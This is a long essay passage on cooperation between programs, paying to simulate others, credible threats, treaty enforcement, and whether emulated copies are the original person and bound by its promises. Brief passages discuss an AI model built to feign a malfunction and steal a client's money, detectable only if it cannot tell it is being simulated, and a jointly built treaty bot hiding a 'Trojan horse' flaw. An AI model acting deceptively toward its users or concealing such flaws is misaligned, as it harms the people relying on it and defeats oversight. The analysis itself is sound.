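So far each collector has had a fixed disposition and the other has tried to detect it. Things get more complicated if each can base her choice on how the other is choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the example of one player who adopts the rule "do the same as the other" and another who adopts "do the opposite". No pair of choices satisfies both rules. If both adopt "do the same", two pairs satisfy both rules, and the rules don't determine which pair they will choose.

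Nigel Howard kept strategies from depending on each other in a circle by arranging them in levels, so that a player could respond only to strategies from a lower level than her own. He found that with enough levels, cooperation became an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. In this equilibrium, one player imitates the other, who cooperates only with an imitator. But it isn't clear how two people would decide who imitates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also asks why either player should expect the other to act on her visible intention if she would gain by ignoring it when the time comes.

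Computer programs avoid the second problem, because a program can't later depart from its instructions. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who each submit a program to choose for them, with each program able to read the other's text. Suppose Nora submits this one: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, post the coin; otherwise keep it." If Felix submits the same text, both coins are posted and he gets $200. If he submits anything else, Nora's program keeps her coin and he gets $100 at most. Neither player can do better than to copy the other's program.

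Tennenholtz's program is fragile because it checks the other program's wording and ignores its behaviour. If Felix writes "send" where Nora wrote "post", both programs keep their coins, even though Nora and Felix would both have been glad to trade. Strangers would have to agree on the exact wording beforehand.

A more forgiving program would run the other one, see what it does, and do the same. But Felix's program may be trying to run Nora's, which is running his, and so on without end. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) solves this by having the program sometimes post its coin without looking. Suppose it does so 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, but each has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain stops after about twenty steps on average. The last program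 posts its coin, the one simulating it does the same, and so on back to the start. Both programs therefore post their coins, even if they are worded quite differently.

A program that always keeps its coin will exploit this one 5% of the time. But Felix could expect only $110 from submitting such a program, compared with $200 from submitting one like Nora's.

Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues took another route in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Two such programs might seem doomed to wait for each other, since each will cooperate only if the other provably will. A result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that they don't. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable,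 then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Applied to the two programs, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take the statement "both programs will cooperate".
2. If it were provable, each program would find a proof that the other will cooperate, and so both would cooperate.
3. The system can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove the statement.
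5. Each program finds the proof, and they cooperate.

The programs do need enough time to find the proof. They would also cooperate with a program that posts its coin to everyone, even though they could have had both coins by defecting. The philosopher Peter Danielson favours a less generous rule called reciprocal cooperation, under which an agent cooperates only if the other would cooperate in return and would defect if the agent defected. He wrote a program that roughly follows this rule and still cooperates with copies of itself. Against an unconditional cooperator it scores 1, whereas his version of Gauthier's constrained maximiser scores 2/3.

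Proofs and matching texts suit short programs with a clear structure, and Leskelä doubts that capable minds will be like that. Oesterheld's version requires only that Nora can *run* Felix's program, which two emulations could in principle do for each other without understanding each other. But unlike a short program, an emulated Felix could change his mind after the simulation ended, so Nora would have to simulate him up to the moment he posted his coin.

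### Paying to look

Running another mind to check its commitments would cost money, so someone able to do it may choose not to. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn in advance what the other will do.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage the money. If Bobble is honest, she and the company will split a $50,000 profit. But Bobble could instruct the assistant to feign a malfunction and take all $150,000. Alice foresees this and keeps her money in the bank. Bobble then shares some of the assistant's code, so that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in isolation and see whether it would rob her. The assistant either can't tell that it is in a simulation or can't act on that knowledge, so Daniel's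 suspicions don't arise.

In the equilibrium that Kovařík and colleagues describe, Alice and Bobble both act partly at random. Bobble cheats 7% of the time, while Alice checks five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking. If Bobble were always honest, Alice would be wasting her $7,000 by checking, but if she stopped, Bobble would do better to rob her.

At these odds, neither side can gain by changing its strategy. If Alice trusts Bobble without checking, she has a 93% chance of gaining $25,000 and a 7% chance of losing $100,000, which averages $16,250. If she checks, she avoids the loss but pays $7,000, which also averages $16,250. Bobble gets $25,000 if it is honest. If it cheats, it has a one-in-six chance of getting $150,000, which also averages $25,000. Both are better off than if Alice had kept her money in the bank, but Bobble still cheats 7% of the time.

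If the programmer's fee fell to $1,000, Bobble would cheat 1% of the time instead of 7%, but Alice would check exactly as often as before. If it rose above $20,000, the arrangement would collapse, because checking would cost Alice more than she could gain from it. At any fee, there is also a second equilibrium in which Bobble nearly always cheats and Alice, expecting this, walks away without checking. The scanner therefore makes trust possible only if Alice expects it to be worth using.

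Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both sides better off in a wide class of games like this one, where the only obstacle is that one side can't trust the other. In other games it can help one side at the other's expense. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulator benefits, as a goalkeeper would if she could foresee every penalty.

More surprisingly, being able to read someone can be a disadvantage. The payoffs in one of their games would fit a woman ordering a kitchen from a builder, who has to buy materials for either a basic or a luxury kitchen before he sees her order. If they both choose basic, she gets 2 and he gets 1. If they both choose luxury, she gets 1 and he gets 2. If she orders luxury and he has bought basic materials, he gives her a basic kitchen at the luxury price, so she gets 0 and he gets 3. If she orders basic and he has bought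 luxury materials, the job falls through and both get 0.

When she can't see what he has bought, he does better with basic materials whatever she orders. She knows this, so she orders the basic kitchen and gets 2. Now suppose everyone knows that she always looks in his van first. He buys luxury materials, because when she sees them her best choice is to order luxury. She does, and gets 1 instead of the 2 she got when she couldn't look.

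Simulation can also harm both players if their cooperation depends on privacy. For example, a lodger might rent a room only if she can keep her jewellery in a safe. If her landlord could simulate her choosing the combination, she would live elsewhere, and he would lose the rent.

### Threats and one-sided reading

Visible commitments make threats as well as promises believable. Suppose a man demands $10,000 from the owner of a warehouse worth $50,000 and threatens to burn it down if she refuses. He would gain nothing by burning it and might go to prison, so she may well ignore him. If a scan showed more than a 20% chance that he would carry out the threat, she would lose less on average by paying.

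In *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä accepts that credible commitments would make threats more efficient, but thinks they would help promises more. Many ways of verifying an intention need the other side's help. Two traders will gladly share the cost of a scan that lets them do business, but a blackmail victim has no reason to help her blackmailer prove that he is serious. A kidnapper could hardly get a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract obliging him to kill his hostages. Threats can be verified without the victim's help if they use a device so simple that anyone can see how it works, such as a bomb wired to a timer. Such devices suit threats, but they can't represent the terms of a complicated trade.

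This is reassuring only while verification is expensive or needs consent. If the blackmailer could publish a scan that everyone trusted, the owner would find it hard to avoid hearing about it. Her best protection might be a scan of her own, showing that she ignores threats, like the man in Parfit's coconut story. But if the blackmailer had already made himself unable to back down, the warehouse would burn even though both people were perfectly transparent.

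When two sides are bargaining over price and only one can read the other, the one who can read tends to get the better deal. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $300,000 for a house and the seller would accept $250,000. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle near the middle. If the seller can read the buyer, she can ask for $299,000 and refuse to go lower. Alice's checks on Bobble don't harm him in this way, because the terms were already fixed and the only remaining danger was that Bobble would steal. So a borrower who has agreed an interest rate has much less to fear from a scan than one who is still negotiating it.

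Gauthier's theory has a related weakness. It gives self-interested people a reason to treat others fairly only if those others can spot a cheat and have something to offer. A straightforward maximiser whose intentions others can't read has no reason to reform, and even a constrained maximiser has no self-interested reason to be fair to someone with nothing to offer.

People who can rely on each other will not necessarily do anything good. In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, two suspects cooperate by not confessing. If they are guilty, reading each other's minds would help them get away with the crime. Bostrom and Shulman worry that better technology for coordination would help terrorists and price-fixing cartels, and would let despots rely less on the support of a wider elite. They add that peace between countries might become harder to keep if governments could reliably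 stop their people from revolting against a war. A dictator who could verify every soldier's loyalty with a scan would no longer have to worry about disloyal troops.

### Treaties between rivals

Rival states face the collectors' dilemma with far more at stake. Each might prefer that neither develops a dangerous weapon, but each would like to have it if the other doesn't, and neither can inspect all of the other's laboratories. Shulman imagines two such states, each governed by copies of a different emulation. They sign a treaty and police it with joint teams containing copies from both sides.

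The teams would run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Every member could see what the team's sensors were recording and would have its own way to raise the alarm, so one side's copies couldn't silence the other's. Inspectors who go everywhere will learn military secrets, so Shulman proposes two safeguards. Their messages to the outside would be public and very short, which leaves little room for codes. The program would also regularly return them to an earlier saved state, so they would forget what they had seen.

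This arrangement is attractive because neither state has to read the other's mind. Each only has to trust its own copies, whose loyalties it can test at home, as the bank tested Daniel. But if a laboratory spread a forbidden project over a year, so that no single visit looked suspicious, inspectors who lost their memories every evening might never detect it. They would need to leave notes for their successors, and the notes could contain secrets. Each state would also have to be sure that the computer its copies ran on, possibly in the rival's territory, was running the program that both had approved.

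Shulman thinks that such teams could grow into a single authority able to police the world, perhaps with one monitor for every resident. He values this because it could stop a ruinous race between emulations to alter themselves in dangerous ways. He also recognises that the same methods could sustain "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The monitors would enforce whatever they were loyal to, and their loyalty would not fade, because each would be replaced by a fresh copy before it could change its mind.

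Bostrom and Shulman propose replacing the two teams with a treaty bot, a single artificial agent that both sides had built. Part of its appeal is that it could exercise judgement. Suppose two countries share a river and agree that each may take a "reasonable" amount of water in a drought. A court might argue for years about what that means, and no simple machine could apply it. A sufficiently intelligent treaty bot could decide case by case, using standards that both sides had examined in advance. They think the bot would need to be at least as intelligent as a human being for many treaties.

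Building the bot together is supposed to let each side understand it. Bostrom and Shulman concede that this fails if one side can hide what they call a "Trojan horse", a flaw that the other side can't find, such as an instruction to overlook a certain kind of violation. They suggest instead that the less sophisticated side design the bot and the more sophisticated side inspect it. The weaker side then needn't fear a flaw it couldn't detect, and the stronger side is good enough at inspection to protect itself. But this works only if the weaker side can design a capable enough bot, which becomes less likely as the gap in ability grows.

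Even if both sides trusted a bot to enforce a treaty, they would first have to agree on terms, and Bostrom and Shulman are less confident that AI would help with that. Suppose the river treaty is worth $100 million a year in total, and each country has visibly and irrevocably committed to accepting no less than $60 million a year. Each can read the other perfectly, so both know there will be no treaty, because their demands add up to $120 million.

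## Whether the copy is the person who was scanned

Shulman's treaty inspectors and the bank's clerks are emulations, so each must have come from a person who was once scanned. Suppose Daniel was a married man of forty before he became an emulation. This could have happened in three ways. In a destructive scan, technicians slice up his brain, record its structure and start one copy. In a harmless scan, a machine records his brain without damaging it, and he goes home to his wife while the copy starts work. In gradual replacement, surgeons replace 1% of his brain each month with circuits that do the same job, until none of the original tissue is left after 100 months.

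Even if each method works perfectly, so that the emulation is conscious and has all of Daniel's memories, intentions and quirks, it may still not be Daniel. If it is, he survives a destructive scan and continues as the emulation. If it isn't, the scan kills him, and his job goes to somebody who sincerely but mistakenly believes he is Daniel.

The dispute about copies is over whether the copy and the person scanned are "numerically identical", meaning that they are one person rather than two. Philosophers call things that are exactly alike "qualitatively identical", and two people could be alike in this way without being the same person. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines having a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. He would still be alive if someone killed the twin, and he would be dead if someone killed him, though the twin's survival might console him beforehand. Someone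 can also remain the same person without remaining alike, since a person at forty has little in common with who they were at four.

### One procedure described in two ways

Most people have a strong first reaction to cases like these, but the reaction depends on how the case is described. Bernard Williams showed this in *The Self and the Future* (1970). Two men, call them Arthur and Brian, are about to enter a machine that will put each man's memories and character into the other's brain. Afterwards, the experimenters will give $100,000 to the person in one body and torture the person in the other. They ask each man to choose, on purely selfish grounds, which body should get the money.

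Arthur chooses Brian's body. If the experimenters do as he asks, the person who wakes up in that body remembers Arthur's life, remembers making the choice, and is very glad he made it. The two men seem to have swapped bodies.

Williams then describes the procedure differently. A captor tells Arthur that he is going to torture him tomorrow. Arthur is terrified, and the captor adds some further details, one at a time:

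1. Before the torture, Arthur will lose all his memories.
2. His character will change as well.
3. He will acquire false memories of a life that nobody has lived.
4. In fact, his new memories and character will match those of a real man, Brian.
5. The captor will copy them from Brian's brain, leaving Brian as he was.
6. Brian will get Arthur's memories and character in return.

None of this gives Arthur an obvious reason to stop being afraid. Amnesia sounds like one more misfortune on top of the torture. At the fifth step, the man in Arthur's body can't be Brian, because Brian is still walking around with his own memories. The sixth step changes only what happens to Brian, but it completes the exchange, so the captor has now described what the machine does. If Arthur is right to be afraid at every step, he will still be in his own body afterwards, and he should have asked for the money to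 go to the person in that body.

Someone who thinks that a person continues to exist only where their memories do can reply that Arthur ceases to exist within the first step or two, and that his fear of what happens after that is mistaken. But then a disease that destroyed a man's memory and changed his character would also end his existence, and few families would say that of a sick relative. Williams found the puzzle baffling. He tentatively suggested that Arthur should pass the pain to the other body, but added that this would be risky.

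A destructive scan can also be described in two ways. A salesman might tell Daniel, "We'll move you into a computer, and you'll wake up there tomorrow." A surgeon might tell him, "We'll cut your brain into slices, and then we'll start a program that has your memories." Daniel might look forward to the scan after hearing the salesman and refuse it after hearing the surgeon, although both plan to do the same thing. To decide who is right, he needs a theory of what it takes for a person to continue.

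### The same animal or the same mind

On biological theories, a person continues as long as a certain living thing does. Eric Olson defended a theory of this kind in *The Human Animal* (1997), arguing that people are organisms. If he is right, Daniel dies in a destructive scan and is unaffected by a harmless one. In either case, the copy is a new person who mistakenly thinks he had a childhood.

Gradual replacement is harder to judge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, replacing someone's brain might be like replacing his liver. If the circuits stay in Daniel's skull and keep his body alive, he may survive as an animal with an artificial organ. If they run on a distant computer and somebody switches off his body, he dies when it does. Other biological theorists, who tie survival to the brain rather than to the whole organism, would probably have to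 say that he dies at some point during the 100 months.

There is a good argument for Olson's view. The organism in Daniel's chair has a healthy human brain, so it would be odd if it couldn't think. If it can think and Daniel is not that organism, then two thinkers are sitting in the chair, and it is hard to see how Daniel could know which one he is.

The usual objection to the biological view is that people seem to go where their brains go. If surgeons put Daniel's brain into another man's empty head, the person who woke up would remember Daniel's wedding and ask for Daniel's wife. On Olson's view, Daniel would still be the body left without a brain. Biological theorists generally concede that this is hard to accept. One reply involves a patient whose tumour will kill him unless surgeons replace his brain with a donated one, which would wipe out his memories and plans. It isn't obvious that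 he would be dead after the operation, just as it isn't obvious that Arthur can stop worrying.

According to psychological theories, a person's survival depends on their mind. A simple version requires memory, but this leads to a contradiction. An old woman might remember her career as a lawyer but have forgotten a library fine she paid as a student, which she still remembered as a lawyer. The memory requirement would then make the student the same person as the lawyer, and the lawyer the same person as the old woman, but not the student the same person as the old woman, which is impossible. Theorists therefore appeal to psychological continuity, in which overlapping chains of memory, belief, intention and character link a person at different times. Each link must be causal, as when Daniel believes today that his wife is called Claire largely because he believed it yesterday.

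On this view, Daniel survives gradual replacement and probably survives a destructive scan too. As Olson explains, the mental states of the person in the computer would resemble Daniel's and result from them, much as Daniel's states today result from his states yesterday. But even psychological theorists disagree about whether a scanner is the right sort of cause. Sydney Shoemaker thought that a person could move from one body to another if a machine copied his brain states across, but Peter Unger disagreed.

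The difficulty arises when the scan is harmless, because the man and the copy are then both psychologically continuous with Daniel, so both ought to be Daniel. But then they would have to be the same person, and they aren't, since one can be asleep in Leeds while the other is at work in Bath. *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism* (2025) describes how critics extend this objection to copying in general. They argue that if one copy could be Daniel, several could, and nobody can become several people, so not even a single copy is Daniel.

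Many psychological theorists answer that a person survives only if *exactly one* later person is continuous with him. This avoids the contradiction, but its consequences are hard to accept. If copying brain states is enough for continuity, Daniel dies even though the scan does him no physical harm, and the man who gets off the table is somebody new. Daniel would have lived if a technician had dropped the disk before anyone could start the copy.

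### Rivals for the same past

Robert Nozick's closest continuer theory, from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), handles the harmless scan more sensibly. On this theory, a person survives as whoever continues him most closely, as long as that continuer is close enough. After a harmless scan, the man with Daniel's old brain continues him more closely than the copy does, so that man is Daniel and the copy is not. After a destructive scan, the copy has no competitor, so the copy is Daniel. Daniel also survives gradual replacement, because there is again no competitor.

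But Nozick's theory makes who someone is depend on events that may have nothing to do with him. Suppose Daniel is under anaesthetic for the harmless scan, and the copy wakes up in another city. If Daniel recovers, the copy is a new person with Daniel's memories, but if Daniel dies, the copy is Daniel and has been married for twelve years. The copy's own mind might be the same either way. Ties are also awkward for the theory. If technicians destroy Daniel's brain and start one copy, he survives, but if they start two equally good copies, he presumably doesn't, because neither is closer to him than the other.

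David Lewis proposed in *Survival and Identity* (1976) that the original and the copy were two people all along. He thought a person consists of stages spread out in time, as a road consists of stretches spread out in space. Two roads can share a stretch and then fork. Similarly, if a harmless scan lies in Daniel's future, two people share his body and thoughts until the day of the scan. Then they separate, and both survive. If nobody ever makes a second continuer, as in a destructive scan or gradual replacement, there is only one person throughout.

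Lewis's account avoids the contradiction without implying that anyone dies. However, it makes the number of people in a room depend on what somebody does later. If the bank later starts 300 copies of Daniel and leaves him alive, there were 301 people in his chair when he ate breakfast, and none of them could tell. When he wonders, the night before, "Will I wake up in the computer?", his question has no single answer, because 300 of the people thinking it will and one won't. Lewis's account also works only if people have temporal stages as parts, which is disputed.

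### Whether it matters who is who

Parfit thought these theorists were trying too hard to save identity. Suppose surgeons can move each half of Daniel's brain into a different empty head. If only one half survived, psychological theorists would say that Daniel survived with it. If both halves survived, the two resulting people couldn't both be Daniel, and on Parfit's view neither would be. But Daniel would be foolish to ask the surgeons to destroy one half so that he could go on existing. Parfit concluded that what people have reason to want is that somebody in the future will be psychologically continuous with them, even if that person is not them.

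So Daniel doesn't need to know whether the copy is him. If his life is going well, a destructive scan or gradual replacement is about as good as ordinary survival. After a harmless scan, he still has his own life, and the copy also has everything worth wanting from it.

That is harder to believe when you are the one being scanned. Parfit imagines a booth on Earth that records his body, destroys it and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds a replica. Years later he uses a new model that doesn't destroy his body but damages his heart. He will die within days, while his replica on Mars is healthy. Parfit held that dying while the replica lives on is nearly as good as surviving, but many people would be just as frightened as if there were no replica. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, points out that Parfit himself had some lingering doubt that he would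 survive the booth. His view also gives little help with dividing things that two people can't both have, such as Daniel's flat, even if the man and the copy are both continuous with Daniel.

### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers sets out an argument for each side, and both sound convincing. The pessimistic one starts from the harmless scan:

1. After a harmless scan, the copy is not Daniel.
2. If the copy is not Daniel after a harmless scan, it is not Daniel after a destructive one.
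3. So the copy is not Daniel after a destructive scan.

The second premise seems right because destroying a brain adds nothing to the copy. Nozick would deny it, since destroying the brain removes the copy's rival for being the same person. Chalmers thinks the optimist does better to treat the harmless scan like Parfit's divided brain. Daniel would then survive, in the sense that matters, as both the original man and the copy.

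The optimistic argument starts from gradual replacement:

1. Daniel survives when surgeons replace his brain over 100 months.
2. If he survives that, he also survives when they replace it all at once.
3. So he survives a destructive scan.

Anyone who denies the first premise has to say when Daniel dies. Losing a particular 1% of his brain can hardly be what kills him, and if the surgeons worked one neuron at a time, the loss of a single cell would have to be fatal. He might instead die gradually, but ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, and few people think this slowly kills anyone. Chalmers adds that Daniel could stay awake throughout, with one unbroken stream of consciousness running from the old brain to the new one.

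He supports the second premise by imagining the operation sped up. If Daniel survives 100 months of it, he should survive the same changes over a few hours, then minutes, then seconds, and it is hard to see why an instant should be different. The pessimist can reply that the stages in between are essential. A ship that gets new planks one by one remains the same ship, but a replica built from scratch is arguably a new one. In the slow operation, each new circuit joins a brain that is already running as Daniel's, which doesn't happen in a destructive scan.

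This reply seems stronger than the premise it answers, because the best reason to think Daniel survives the slow operation was his unbroken stream of consciousness, and a sudden operation might break that stream. Chalmers is fairly confident that a person survives gradual replacement. He instinctively leans towards optimism about destructive scans too, but he would hesitate before having one.

### One play, many copies

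Some philosophers prefer to say that a person can branch, so that a single stream of consciousness continues in both the man and the copy. If they mean that both are numerically identical with Daniel, they face the same contradiction again. If they mean only that he continues in both, their view is hard to tell apart from Parfit's.

Walker avoids the contradiction with Charles Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, there are twenty tokens of it but only one type. *Hamlet* is also a type, so people can still read it even though Shakespeare's manuscript has disappeared. Walker thinks that "the same person" can likewise mean the same token or the same type. A destructive scan destroys the token and preserves the type. After a harmless scan, the man is the same token and the same type as before, while the copy is only the same type, which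 explains why the man has the better claim to be Daniel. Gradual replacement would presumably preserve both, if a token can survive a change of parts.

Walker supports this with a story about a scholar who will have a severe stroke within twelve hours. Aliens can't prevent it, but they offer to make a replica of her with healthy arteries, on condition that only one of the two bodies survives. He reports that most people he asked would keep the replica, although most people he asked about Parfit's booth would refuse to use it. On his account, losing the token is a real loss, worth bearing to save a mind but not to avoid three weeks on a spaceship. His sample was small and informal, and some of the people who chose the replica may have done so because that outcome was better for everyone else.

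Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, agrees that a person could survive uploading only if a mind were an abstract object, with as many possible instances as a book has copies. But he argues that the leading theories of identity take minds to be particular, concrete things. It also makes little sense to fear for an abstract object, since a type can't feel anything and the torture that Arthur's captor has planned would hurt a token. And Daniel, unlike the text of a play, changes every day, so Walker needs a way to decide how much a copy can change before it belongs to a different type.

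### What philosophers believe

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey completed by 1,785 philosophers, 23% of those invited. About 44% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity, 19% a biological view, and 15% the view that identity is a further fact beyond physical or psychological continuity.

When asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, 35.2% of respondents said the person would survive and 40.1% said he would die. Fewer, 27.5%, thought a person would survive having their brain replaced with a digital emulation, and 54.2% thought the person would die. Doubts about whether a computer can be conscious may explain much of the gap, because an emulation with a mind would preserve the person's psychology, as the teletransporter does. The emulation question also didn't distinguish slow replacement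 from a sudden scan, a difference Chalmers considers very important.

People's theories of personal identity seem to affect whether they think a person would survive teletransportation. In a similar survey from 2009, 67% of those who held a psychological view thought the person would survive, compared with 12% of those who held a biological view. Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that a majority of philosophers is likely to be right. But twice as many philosophers think a destructive scan would kill Daniel as think he would survive, so he could hardly call it safe.

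### Likeness for prediction, identity for blame

The bank can test Daniel without settling whether the copy is him. To predict what he will do, it needs a copy that is like him, at the moment of choice, in whatever respects affect the choice. A perfect twin would do just as well, and the copy need not even be conscious. In Elga's Dr. Evil case, Dr. Evil couldn't tell whether he was the original or the duplicate, but because the two were so alike, he could predict very well what his duplicate would do.

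Other concerns seem to require more than similarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* lists survival, moral responsibility and compensation among the matters to which identity seems relevant. Ownership seems to be another, since a stranger who happened to be exactly like Daniel wouldn't own Daniel's flat.

Suppose that a bank is considering Daniel for a job, and technicians give him a harmless scan on Monday morning. By Tuesday, he and the copy have lived apart for a day. If the copy accepts a staged bribe, Daniel would very probably have accepted the same offer, unless something had happened to him since the scan, such as a call from a hospital about his daughter. The bank could allow for that by giving the copy the same news. It might reasonably refuse to employ Daniel, as it might after reading a bad reference, but it couldn't fairly fine him for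 taking a bribe, because he hasn't taken one.

Responsibility for the stolen $500 is more difficult to settle. The copy remembers taking the money and may be ashamed. If Olson or Nozick is right, the copy didn't exist on Sunday and can't have stolen anything. If Lewis is right, both the man and the copy were there on Sunday, and both stole the money.

Walker thinks the law should treat the copy as the person it remembers being. He imagines a man called McCoy, who kills an enemy and then steps into a machine that destroys him and builds a replica. If the law based identity on the body, the replica would be a new person, innocent of the killing, and anyone who didn't mind replacing his body could get away with murder. In *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (2020), Walker likewise argues that theories which rule out branching reach badly wrong conclusions about criminal punishment.

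That is a good reason to hold McCoy's replica to account, but it may not show that the replica is McCoy. According to *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015), people can be complicit in a past act, open to criticism for it or liable for it even if they did not perform it. A court could therefore make the copy repay the client without deciding whether he is McCoy.

Survival and blame may be separate questions. *Asymmetric Personal Identity* describes "Backward Lookers", who have pasts but care nothing for their futures and form no intentions. One might judge that none of them will persist into the future. If that is right, a copy could look back on Sunday's theft as his own even though Daniel, looking forward, had no reason to think he would survive as the copy.

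Suppose ten years have passed. Daniel has divorced, lost money and started gambling, while the copy has worked in a quiet office and lost interest in money. If the copy refuses a bribe, the bank learns little about Daniel. If he and the copy would now make the same choice 80% of the time, and two unrelated clerks would agree 78% of the time, the bank might almost as well test a stranger. Starting a fresh copy from the old file wouldn't help much either, because it would show how Daniel would have behaved ten years ago. To predict how he would behave now, the bank would need a new scan.

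The man's responsibility for Sunday's theft hasn't lapsed in the same way. He may deserve more leniency if he has changed, but he is still the same suspect.

Bostrom and Shulman point out that several instances of an AI could be more closely related to one another than a person is to himself at a much earlier or later time. They suggest that such instances might share rights and responsibilities, such as a reputation. Sharing a reputation makes sense, because people use reputations to predict behavior. But if similarity also determined blame, then ten years after a theft a court could let the thief go and punish a new copy made from a scan taken around the time of the theft, because the copy would be more like the man who stole.

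## Who is bound by a promise after copying or change

Ann borrows $1,000 from Ravi in March and promises to repay him in June. In April, technicians give her a harmless scan and create a copy of her, who finds a job and lives next door. Both women remember making the promise, and Ravi wants to know which one owes him the money.

Theories of identity differ on whether the copy borrowed anything, but a court could adopt a rule without settling that question. It could hold only the original liable for the debt, hold each woman liable for all of it, split it equally between them, or hold neither liable. The table shows how much Ravi could collect under each rule, assuming he can't collect more than he lent.

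| Who owes the debt | Both can pay | Only the original can pay | Only the copy can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original alone | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Each in full | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Each by halves | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If only the original Ann owes the money, Ravi is no worse off than before, as long as she can still pay. But she could give her savings to the copy and then declare bankruptcy, and a destructive scan would leave no original to pay him. When a debtor dies, courts already pay creditors out of the estate before the heirs receive anything. They could similarly let Ravi claim up to $1,000 of whatever the copy received from Ann, without deciding whether the copy *is* Ann.

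On some psychological theories of personal identity, Ann ceased to exist when the copy woke up, which might seem to cancel her debt. If it did, and a scan cost $200, anyone who owed more than that could save money by being scanned. Lenders would foresee this, so honest borrowers would struggle to get loans unless they gave up the right to copy themselves.

Halving the debt looks fair to the two women, especially if they also divided Ann's savings equally. It is less fair to Ravi, who loses $500 if either of them runs out of money. Ann could also split the debt into smaller parts by making more copies. With 19 copies, each of the 20 women would owe $50, and Ravi wouldn't sue any of them if each claim cost him $60.

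Making each woman liable for the full debt protects Ravi best. If he could collect the full amount from both, he would get $2,000 for a $1,000 loan and might pay for more copies of the borrower. It makes more sense to let him pursue either woman until he has his $1,000 back, which lawyers call joint and several liability. Whoever repaid him could then claim $500 from the other. If each woman had an independent 10% chance of being unable to pay, Ravi's risk of losing everything would fall from 10% to 1%, but two people with the same skills and habits may well both go broke at the same time.

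This rule can be hard on the copy, who might have to repay money that Ann spent before the scan. It would be harder still if a thief had made the copy without Ann's permission, because the copy would then wake up in debt through no choice of her own or Ann's. But if Ann chose to make the copy, Ravi shouldn't bear the cost of a decision he had no part in.

Other promises need other rules. Suppose Ann had promised an employer to keep a recipe secret. If that promise bound only the original, the copy could sell the recipe the next day, so both women have to keep the secret. If Ann had promised to work 40 hours a week, binding both women in full would give the employer twice the hours he agreed to.

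Whether the copy has a *moral* obligation depends partly on how promises create obligations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises describes several kinds of theory about this. On a "normative power" theory, people can put themselves under an obligation just by promising, so the copy owes nothing unless she is the person who promised. On an "expectation" theory, the obligation comes from leading someone to count on something, and Ravi wasn't counting on a copy unless Ann had told him about the scan. On a "conventionalist" theory such as Hume's, promises bind because of a shared practice. This theory leaves the most room for choosing a rule by its effects, since a society that began to copy people could extend the practice to the copies.

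### Restoring a copy from before the promise

Ann's copy at least remembers the promise. Suppose the bank saves the state of one of its emulated clerks, Daniel, at noon. At three o'clock he promises a client a $400 refund if she keeps her account open, and she agrees. At four the bank deletes him and starts a fresh copy from the noon file. When the client calls about her refund, the new Daniel says he knows nothing about it, and a scan would confirm that he is telling the truth.

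The restored Daniel comes from a file that is older than the promise, so his case differs somewhat from that of the woman who promised to water her neighbour's plants and then forgot. He and the three o'clock Daniel both continue the Daniel who existed at noon, but neither continues the other. It therefore seems wrong to accuse the restored Daniel of breaking his word. Someone might reply that there is only one clerk, who has lost four hours, like a man who makes a promise while drunk and remembers nothing the next day. The client may find that description natural, because the clerk has the same name and voice.

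If Daniel was speaking for the bank, she doesn't need to settle the matter. The bank would owe her the refund even if he had resigned at four, so it owes her now. If restoring a clerk cancelled his promises, the bank could avoid paying any refund he promised that afternoon by restoring him at closing time.

A personal promise is harder to deal with. Suppose Daniel had offered to write a reference for the client's son. The bank was not a party to that promise, but it has deleted the only person who clearly owed her the letter. It should at least tell the new Daniel, who could decide to write it. It might also be able to restore the Daniel who made the promise. Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time, so the bank may have a file from just after three. He also expects emulations to want reliable records of their copying history,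 which would let a client check whether the clerk she is dealing with remembers their last conversation.

If Daniel works for himself, the client might seek the refund from his other copies. Hanson calls the copies of one original human a "clan", and predicts that clans will be units of finance and liability because emulations will trust them more than people now trust families or identical twins. A thousand Daniels could cover the refund at 40 cents each. They would have a good reason to pay, since clients who had lost money to one Daniel would hesitate to hire another.

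It is less clear when a copy stops belonging to the group. Hanson doesn't know whether an emulation's identity would fade gradually or in steps as copies grew apart. If it faded gradually, a Daniel who left ten years ago might owe a smaller share than one who left last week, and somebody would have to measure the difference. A public register would be simpler. Copies could leave it after giving notice, as partners leave a firm, and clients would know which copies would have to pay if a promise were broken.

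Bostrom and Shulman defend shared responsibility by pointing out that people already answer for what they did long ago. A man of fifty is responsible for what he did at thirty even though he can't prevent it now, so holding a copy of Daniel at another desk to a promise he had no chance to prevent may be less unfair than it seems. A stronger objection is that most people at thirty care about themselves at fifty, which gives them a reason to be careful. Shared liability will restrain the Daniel who makes the promise only if he cares what happens to his other copies.

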